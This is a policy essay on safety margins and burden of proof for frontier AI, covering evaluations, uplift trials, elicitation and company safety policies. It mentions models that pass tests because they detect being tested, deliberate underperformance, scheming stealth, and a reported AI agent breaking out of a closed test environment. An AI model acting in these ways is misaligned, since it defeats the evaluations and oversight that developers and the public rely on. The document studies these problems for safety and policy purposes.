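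The numbers are also less reliable than they look for other reasons. Danger comes in degrees, but the formula classes every model as either dangerous or not. The pass rate for dangerous models is estimated from dangers that researchers already know how to build or find, so a new kind of danger may slip through more often. The ratios of several tests can be multiplied only if the tests are independent. Two independent tests, each with a ratio of 3, give a combined ratio of 9, which would cut the chance of danger from 20% to 2.7%. But a model that passes the first test because it detects that it is being tested will probably pass the second for the same reason, so the second pass adds almost no evidence.

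Even so, rough numbers are better than "clearly superior" on its own, because they force both sides to say where they disagree.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, whoever bears the burden of proof loses. For example, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort, including a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A rule requiring proof of danger would have left the protections off for the whole period.

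The published dispute about the burden of proof mostly concerns whether governments should regulate AI before they have strong evidence of harm. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that regulators who wait for very strong evidence will systematically neglect some risks, especially those that are hard to measure or have no precedent. Companies also hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. The three researchers point to the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s, which called for more evidence to delay regulation. They conclude that the first rules should bring evidence to light, and they list 15 goals for such rules.

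*Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that lawmakers should base their rules on scientific evidence about what AI does and use policy to produce more of it. For instance, they could encourage tests before release, require companies to disclose their safety practices, and protect independent researchers who probe the models. The two papers are closer on this point than their titles suggest, but they still disagree about how much a government should do while a risk is plausible and the evidence is still thin.

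Other participants care most about what is lost by waiting. In its recommendations on AI progress, OpenAI says that almost all uses of AI at around today's level should face minimal additional regulation, and it treats superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a separate case. People who take this view can argue that delay gives up fairly certain benefits for a chance of preventing speculative harms.

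Much of the decision depends on how much worse a wrong cut is than a wrong refusal in the calculation above. If it is 49 times as bad, a 7.7% chance of danger is far too high. Someone who considers it only 9 times as bad should accept any chance below 10%, so the same passed test is sufficient. These two people could agree on every fact about the model and still reach opposite decisions. A ratio of 999 would require a test that no more than about 0.4% of dangerous models pass. A reviewer can avoid such impossible demands by cutting a component in small steps, since a small mistaken cut does less harm than mistakenly removing the whole component.

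A request for a smaller margin is narrower than a new law, and the case for putting the burden of proof on the developer is stronger. The developer is asking for the change, knows the most about the model, and can run more tests if the first ones are inconclusive. Delay is a reasonable worry if the reviewer won't say what evidence would be sufficient or takes a year to answer, but a published standard and a deadline for decisions address most of that worry.

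### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of two of the largest AI companies each proposed making further progress conditional on safety, but they assigned the burden of proof differently.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in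 September after an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment, and that the pause made it lose ground to competitors. They argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

The proposal works as a penalty default, in which the company has to stop unless it makes the required demonstration. But as Constantin points out, the proposal names no first limit, no one to check compliance and no consequence for breaking the rules. It also leaves "sufficient" undefined. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary that shares its title with the OpenAI post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a company that accepted the principle would have to argue for its safeguards at every threshold, although without a standard of proof it could win that argument every time.

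OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Perplexity may help set a threshold because it gives companies a common scale for capability, but it can't help show that a company has earned the right to pass that threshold. A safe model and a dangerous model of equal ability could have the same perplexity, so its likelihood ratio for telling them apart is close to 1.

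In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and a slower pace of progress across the industry. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), government agencies or licensed testers would have to examine frontier models, and the government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the model presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary decisions.

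On that wording, an official would have to find the risk unacceptable before blocking a model, so a model with inconclusive test results could proceed. Under Altman and Brockman's principle, it would be held back. Amodei's version is better on enforcement, since it makes tests compulsory and gives someone the job of acting on the results, but a safety margin needs the burden of proof in Altman and Brockman's, which requires evidence of safety before a model proceeds. A law could combine the two by blocking models above a threshold until government testers find that they meet criteria published beforehand.

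Anthropic has also taken voluntary steps. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It delayed the start of its next training run from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's aims match what its developers intend.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait between model generations almost absurdly short. If self-improving AI needed six more generations to reach the level that worries him, the waits would total 12 weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. He favours pausing AI research and development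 as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

A waiting period of any length differs from a standard of proof because it ends on a date. On the fifteenth day Anthropic may use the model even if its staff have learned nothing about it. The period is useful if they spend it on tests whose results could extend it. Amodei describes the period as an experiment and a small first step, so Anthropic could still make its end depend on test results.

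### Reductions that no evidence earned

Companies also weaken their precautions for reasons unrelated to what they have learned about their models. The clearest recent case is version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this implied Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place, and that the new version removes this implication. Protection against theft by governments, which the old policy required for more capable models, is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic did not lower any protection already in force.

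The main reason Anthropic gives is the conduct of its competitors. It says the overall risk depends on all developers, so if one pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund report a further justification. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very burdensome measures or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. This is a weakness of strict standards that a company applies to itself. Instead of softening the consequences, a company could let someone else decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

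The two GovAI researchers, Williams and Freund, disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting duties. Some observers have lost trust in Anthropic because they had understood the pause as binding, although a footnote had always allowed exceptions and Anthropic widened it in 2024. Williams and Freund also ask why Anthropic doesn't push harder for regulation if collective action is the problem, and they suggest binding commitments it could keep, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. On balance, they prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it would break under pressure.

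That preference is reasonable, and Anthropic may be right that the world is safer if it keeps going. But a rival is just as likely to be careless whether Anthropic's model is safe or dangerous, so the rival's carelessness has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't justify a reduction in the margin. In the rule R × M ≤ L, Anthropic's argument is a reason to accept a higher L, as with Google's allowance for rival models already on the market, but it doesn't make the estimate of the risk any less uncertain.

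A reviewer should therefore record such a change separately, as a decision to accept more risk, with the name of whoever made it. Anthropic's current policy does part of this. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

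A concession to competition should also end when competition no longer requires it. Anthropic commits to delaying its most capable models, if necessary, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. If some competitors will, but Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make that argument themselves, it will match or exceed their precautions. Anthropic admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either condition applies. In those cases the weaker commitment remains in force, so here too the burden of proof falls on those who advocate caution.

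## Capability evaluations: when a low score counts

AI companies have mostly argued that their models are safe by citing low scores on tests of dangerous skills. If a model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon, a reviewer doesn't need to know whether its filters work. Researchers call this an inability argument. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote an early version for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. It is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

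The argument has four steps:

1. To cause the catastrophe, an attacker would need the model to supply certain abilities.
2. Certain tests stand in for those abilities, so a model that had them would score above a set level.
3. The model scores below that level.
4. Therefore the model can't cause the catastrophe, even with no safeguards.

Goemans and colleagues work through an example in which a technical non-expert uses a model to attack critical national infrastructure. The attacker would need to find and exploit software flaws as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. The tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver looks for a string of text hidden in a vulnerable system. If the non-expert can't match an apprentice even with the model's help, this route poses no unacceptable risk.

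### Where the argument can break

The list of abilities may be wrong. Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. But governments keep some attack methods secret, and new kinds of attack may need different abilities. For these attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release, and Goemans and colleagues accept that the harm could come faster than anyone could respond.

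Even a correct list may not protect anyone. In the cyberattack model of Anterola and colleagues, an attack with k stages succeeds only if every stage does, so its chance of success is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

where each p is the chance of completing that stage after the earlier ones. If one stage is close to impossible, so is the attack. But there may be two ways through a stage. If attackers can enter a network by tricking an employee, with chance p, or by exploiting a software flaw, with chance q, they get in with chance 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). With p = 0.5 and q = 0 (invented numbers), that is still 0.5, so it doesn't help that the model can't exploit flaws. Attackers may also be able to do the missing stage themselves.

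*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak defence against biological misuse because the simplest route needs only foundational lab skills. This challenges the common assumption that the missing stage is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people gain only by working in a laboratory.

The tests may also be poor measures of real-world ability. Setting the level that counts as dangerous requires measuring how non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks without the model. A company that wants to release its model has a reason to pick tasks on which the model does badly. For biology, nobody yet knows how closely test scores track laboratory ability. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026) announces a grant to find out. The score may also be too low because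 the testers didn't try hard enough to draw out the model's abilities or because the model held back.

Google DeepMind later extended the inability argument from misuse to models that secretly pursue their own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) summarises the company's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that to do severe harm this way, a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, meaning a good grasp of what it is and where it is running. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

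Needing only one of two claims to be true may add little safety margin if the same flaw could make both wrong. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that both claims rest on the same method of testing. If each claim has, for example, a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1% if the errors are independent, but could be close to 10% if a flaw in the method affects both. Extra tools and memory might also give the model stealth that it lacked in the tests. The paper reworks the case to depend mainly on oversight and other controls, and gives strong reasons for removing the inability part.

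### What a failed attempt proves

A single success shows that a model can break into a test network, but a failure shows only that the attempt failed. Suppose a model fails a task in all 20 attempts. If its true success rate per attempt is p, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 14%. The testers can therefore rule out only success rates above about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

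A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has an 82% chance of failing all 20 attempts in a test, but an attacker who runs it 500 times has a better than 99% chance of at least one success. After n failures in a row, the highest plausible success rate is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 straight failures. These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that the attacker can keep trying without being caught, which is more realistic for software than for laboratory work.

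Passing a test is limited evidence that a model is dangerous, because the test may be easier than carrying out an attack. But a low score on an easy test is stronger evidence of safety than a low score on a hard one. A model that gets textbook questions about viruses wrong is unlikely to guide a beginner through laboratory work, while a model that fails a problem most virologists also fail might still be a great help to that beginner.

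Frontier models no longer get low scores on easy tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Multiple-choice questions are inexpensive and repeatable, but they now offer little support for an inability argument about a leading model.

Agent tasks, in which a model uses tools and works through many steps, come closer to a real attack. One example from Anterola and colleagues is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. They consider it the best public measure of this sort of ability, though it doesn't directly estimate how often real attacks would succeed. Agent tasks also cover a danger that studies of ordinary users miss, since a skilled attacker can do more by building an automated system around a model than by chatting with it.

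For misuse by beginners, the most direct evidence is a human uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. Results depend heavily on the task, and were very different in a physical laboratory than on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which used only computer tasks, 10 people from non-scientific fields did written tasks and 47 with scientific backgrounds did coding and agent tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that beginners with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet.

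### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The trial's five tasks together modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group anyone was in.

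The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed them (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by about 2.6.

Other results suggested some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks and estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

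The trial was too small, given how hard the work turned out to be. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The result is also out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many had requested several DNA fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve people finished the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%), rather than the 12 in 56 that had made hands-on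 skill look like the main obstacle. The models of mid-2025 had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

So the trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks. A developer can't use it to argue that a model released in late 2026 would do no better.

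### An interval that reaches the limit

A developer might still describe the trial as finding "no significant uplift" and ask for a smaller margin. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a University of California, Berkeley report, advises building safety margins into thresholds to allow for uncertain estimates, and erring on the side of safety when data are limited. Applied to a trial, this means that a result earns no reduction if its confidence interval includes the limit.

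Suppose the reviewer will tolerate at most a doubling of beginners' success rate (an invented limit). The laboratory trial would not earn a reduction, because its interval runs up to 2.62. If a much larger trial found a ratio of 1.4, with an interval from 1.1 to 1.8, it would earn a reduction because the whole interval lies below 2. It would do so even though the result is significant evidence that the model helps, since a significance test only checks whether the effect could be zero, not whether it could be unacceptably large.

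With a limit of 3 instead of 2, the real trial would have earned a reduction for the models it tested, so the reviewer has to set the limit before seeing the data. Choosing it requires some idea of how uplift translates into risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. That prediction is a useful but shaky starting point, because forecasters had also expected success rates of 12% and 27% in the original trial, far above the actual rates.

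The rule requires large trials when success is rare. If a model makes no difference and about 6.6% of people succeed with or without it, a trial needs roughly 620 people in each group to have a 90% chance of an interval that stays below 2. That is eight times the size of the largest trial so far. If 20% succeed, about 175 per group are enough. The tasks also can't be too easy. In the cell-growing task, 55.3% succeeded without AI, so even a perfect model could have raised the rate only 1.8 times, which is less than a doubling.

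Some developers let inconclusive results count in their favour. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study at Amazon in which non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers defined beforehand who counted as a non-expert, which attacks were serious enough to include (at least 100 casualties) and how to measure uplift, which is good practice. They confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks. But their definition requires a statistically significant improvement, so an inconclusive result counts as no uplift. For the other three kinds of weapon, a reviewer should check the upper end of each confidence interval before reducing any safety margin.

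The choice of control group also matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared beginners using the new model, Beam, with beginners using an existing model, Kimi K3, rather than the internet alone. The trial covered one pathogen and its result was not statistically significant, but the developer still used it as one input in judging Beam's marginal risk. Even a large trial of this design would show only how much Beam adds to what Kimi K3 already provides. Ziosi and colleagues warn about this kind of shifting baseline.

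A confidence interval doesn't account for how closely the participants resemble real attackers or the tasks resemble a real attack. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. A result that satisfies the interval rule can therefore justify shrinking a component of the margin, but not removing it.

### The European comparison rule

Running a large trial for every new model would be wasteful if some are plainly no more dangerous than a model that has already been through a full assessment. The European Commission's safety chapter lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

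- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability. The developer may disregard a negligible margin of error and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- There are no known differences in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to think it has risen.

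The developer must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risk is unacceptable. The reference model must also have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. A model with this status doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk, and the developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model.

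The comparison needs its own safety margin, which the chapter says must be "sufficiently wide" to allow for measurement errors and missing information about the reference. Suppose, for illustration, that the reference scores 50 and each model's score is uncertain by 3 points either way. The difference between the scores is then uncertain by about 4.2 points, because independent errors combine as √(3² + 3²). The new model would have to score 45 or lower for the developer to be confident that it isn't more capable than the reference. The chapter doesn't specify a width for the margin, and its allowance for negligible error favors a narrower one.

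Comparing two models is more reliable than judging one alone when testers underestimate both by the same factor, because the ranking is still right. But the rule could let a more dangerous model through. If both models score 98% on a benchmark, the new one may be much more capable in ways the benchmark can't measure. A reviewer should accept only benchmarks on which a more capable model would have room to score higher.

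The condition about "known differences" is a bigger weakness, because a developer who hasn't looked for differences doesn't know of any. The exemption then removes the outside evaluators who might have found them. The developer therefore gains by knowing less, which is the opposite of a penalty default. A reviewer could correct this by requiring a short, documented search for differences before granting the status.

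The exemption for models released before July 2025 worries me less than it might seem to deserve.

Those models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so a new model that is no more capable than one of them probably poses little extra risk. A more practical problem is that if a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the full assessment. During that time, people can keep using the new model even though the main evidence for its safety no longer holds.

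Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses similar reasoning under the company's own policy. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than its earlier model Claude Mythos 5, and kept the protections it already used for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests in this area, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model. Under the European rule, those slightly higher scores would block the status unless the gap was negligible or made no material difference to the risk. Anthropic also says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier because the results are unlikely to change its assessment, but this is sensible only if it has ranked the models correctly.

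### When models solve the tests

Developers are running out of low scores to report for the most capable models. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The same month, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra at the company's Critical level for cyber capability.

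Anthropic still makes an inability argument for the next level up. It judges, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a novel weapon. Evidence for this claim is harder to get, because there are few such experts to compare the model with and a realistic test would itself be dangerous. MCNAIR, which reviewed the judgement externally, notes that the newest automated test it knows of for this level dates from May 2026, three months before the model's release.

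Tests can also stop being informative before people agree on what a model can do. In Anthropic's test of whether a model can run an online influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with a higher risk tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because scores were near the top of the scale and the targets were simulated people. That may be fair, but an inconclusive result leaves the default safety margin in place.

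Once a developer concedes that a model has a dangerous ability, further capability tests can only show how strong the safeguards need to be. Anthropic reasons that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less when the necessary protections are in place. This is true as long as the protections work, so the reviewer needs evidence about the safeguards, the model's behavior and how people use it after release.

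Low scores will remain useful for smaller and older models. They matter most for models whose parameters anyone can download, because users can strip out the safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. If such a model turns out to be capable of serious harm, its developer has very little other evidence of safety to offer.

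## Elicitation: whether the tests reached the model's real ability

A capable model can get a low score because the testers failed to draw out its ability or because the model held back. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test showed and the ability that someone could draw out.

A model's test score can be far below its real ability. In 2025, OpenAI tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), on long-form questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The version meant for release scored 0% because it refused to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model beat the expert baseline of about 20% after OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and trained it further in biology. Anyone with the parameters and some skill could also have removed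 the refusals that produced the first score.

### Where the gap comes from

When a test understates a model's ability, refusals are the easiest cause to spot. Weak prompts are harder to spot because a prompt that works on one model may fail on another. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that when questions were chosen because they drew a skill out of one model, another model might answer little better than by guessing. A developer that reuses last year's prompts on a new model may therefore underestimate what it can do.

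Tests can also understate a model's ability if it lacks the right tools. Most of the improvement in gpt-oss's biology scores came from removing refusals and training it to use a web browser. The same browser hardly helped with hacking exercises, so testers can't assume that a tool that doesn't help in one field won't help in another.

A model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the dangerous skill. When gpt-oss failed at hacking, it often misjudged how long a tool would run, made formatting mistakes or gave up on a promising approach too early. An attacker who writes better software around the model might fix some of these problems. Bugs in the test can also lower a score.

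Testers may also give the model too little computing time or too few attempts. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes ran Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, on the simulated 32-step network attack described earlier. According to NIST, the American standards agency, it reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. But Forkast, a news site, reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The average doesn't show this success, which matters because an attacker can keep trying.

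### What to ask for

Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's safety chapter requires testers to at least match the elicitation ability of the attackers in the scenario they are assessing. They must also match the conditions in which people will use the model, such as the tools and software around it. The chapter lists more computing time, better tools, prompt engineering and further training as the usual elicitation methods.

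This is a sensible minimum, but the developer decides which attackers are relevant. If it imagines a lone amateur, a week of prompting may be enough. If it imagines a criminal group with a research budget, it has to train the model for the task. A reviewer should settle who the attacker is, and roughly what they can spend, before looking at any scores. The reviewer can then ask for:

- scores at several levels of effort, up to the attacker's budget, with the best run as well as the average;
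- results from a version of the model that doesn't refuse;
- results after further training on the dangerous task, if the attacker could do such training;
- a sample of failed runs that a specialist has read by hand;
- an attempt by an outside team with the same access.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry account of current practice, already includes a check on whether a low score reflects refusals or deliberate underperformance rather than a lack of ability. Appendix 3.4 of the European chapter calls for access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and for engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that lower a score. The appendix gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests.

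Reading failed runs helps most when the score is zero. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 solved none of a set of long attack exercises, but it often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in before failing to carry its progress through the later steps. A model that never got started would also score zero, but it would be much further from being dangerous. A reviewer who saw only the scores would give both models the same margin.

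Outside teams do get this kind of access. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of OpenAI's flagship model, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit, received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. That is 15 working days, fewer than the European figure, although a team rerunning benchmarks it has used before needs less time. SecureBio found that the model was highly capable but not distinctly better at biology than earlier models.

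Testing a model after further training is essential if its weights are open, because attackers can do that training themselves. If people can use the model only through the company's servers, this testing matters less for judging ordinary misuse, but it shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy. It is also the best available check on whether the model held back in other tests.

### When scores are still rising

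Suppose two models take the same test, on which a score of 60 marks the dangerous level. The testers spend up to $1,000 of computing time per task, and the reviewer has decided that the relevant attacker could spend $100,000. These numbers are illustrative.

| Spending per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 18 | 20 |
| $10 | 26 | 38 |
| $100 | 34 | 44 |
| $1,000 | 42 | 45 |

Model A has the lower final score, but it gains 8 points with every tenfold increase in spending and shows no sign of stopping. Model B has almost levelled off. The attacker can afford two more tenfold increases, so a rough forecast adds twice the last gain to the last score:

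- Model A: 42 + 2 × 8 = 58
- Model B: 45 + 2 × 1 = 47

If each score is uncertain by 3 points either way, the forecast is uncertain by √(3² + 2²) × 3, or about 11 points, because the last score enters the sum three times and the one before it twice. Model A could therefore score as high as 69 when the attacker uses it, and Model B as high as 58. The reviewer should leave Model A's component for under-elicitation at its default and can consider reducing Model B's. For an attacker with $1 million per task, Model B's forecast is 48 with an uncertainty of 15 points, a range that includes 60, so the evidence doesn't support a reduction against that attacker.

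The forecast assumes that the curve will keep its recent slope, but it may not. A plateau with one method also doesn't show that other methods would fail. When Wallace and colleagues had many copies of gpt-oss answer the same biology questions and took the most common answer, adding copies didn't help. Training had already raised the same model's scores considerably. The curve will also flatten if the model is near the maximum score or is deliberately underperforming.

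Wallace and colleagues also published a real curve of this kind. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. They thought a well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network. The relevant part of the curve therefore depends on the attack as well as the budget.

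### OpenAI's worst-case study

These tests were part of a larger attempt to find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become after its release. The researchers simulated an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They assumed the attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could train this one much further.

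The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without harming its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to answer questions with a web browser, using public and internal datasets and a new set of laboratory protocols to which another model had added errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 exercises and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

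OpenAI compared the trained gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3. In biology, the trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other benchmarks. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It never beat o3 at hacking. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints, and the other methods the researchers tried added at most four percentage points.

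OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even this training hadn't brought the model to the "High" level. In biology, "High" means giving beginners meaningful help to create known threats. The company then released the model.

This is very good evidence about under-elicitation, because OpenAI used the same training methods as for its own leading models, and few attackers could do better. The researchers admit that they still might not have reached the model's full ability, because their datasets were small, the software around the model was simple, and they didn't put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

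The step from the scores to "not High" is weaker because it depends on OpenAI's judgment of o3. The trained model was roughly as capable as o3 in biology, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High level. But o3 outscored most virology experts on the troubleshooting questions mentioned earlier. If OpenAI misjudged o3, it would have misjudged gpt-oss too, however thorough the elicitation.

The comparison with other open-weight models has a different flaw, because Wallace and colleagues trained only gpt-oss for harm. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. The conclusion that gpt-oss added little therefore holds where another model scored as high without such training. But where gpt-oss scored higher, the comparison can't show how much of its lead came from the training. The researchers also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could still bring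 open models to a dangerous level.

### Open models in 2026

Open models have advanced a good deal since then. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models match the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A developer that releases an open model now can't rely on the reassuring result for gpt-oss and has to repeat the work.

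*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers can train open models for harmful uses or undo their safety training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats testing under hostile fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as necessary before an open release, because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what the model could do.

Some developers now try to lower the model's ability itself by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed data about hacking before publishing the model's parameters in 2026. Tests of the published version show only what it can do without that data. To set a safety margin, the reviewer needs the model's score after someone has trained it on the removed data.

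AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the nearest counterpart that year to OpenAI's study, tests how well filtering holds up in specialised protein models rather than general-purpose ones. Filtering lowered the dangerous ability and left other abilities largely intact, but the protection didn't necessarily last once someone fine-tuned the model. A low score that depends on missing data therefore shouldn't justify a smaller safety margin until the developer has tried to teach the model the missing material.

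### Models that hold back

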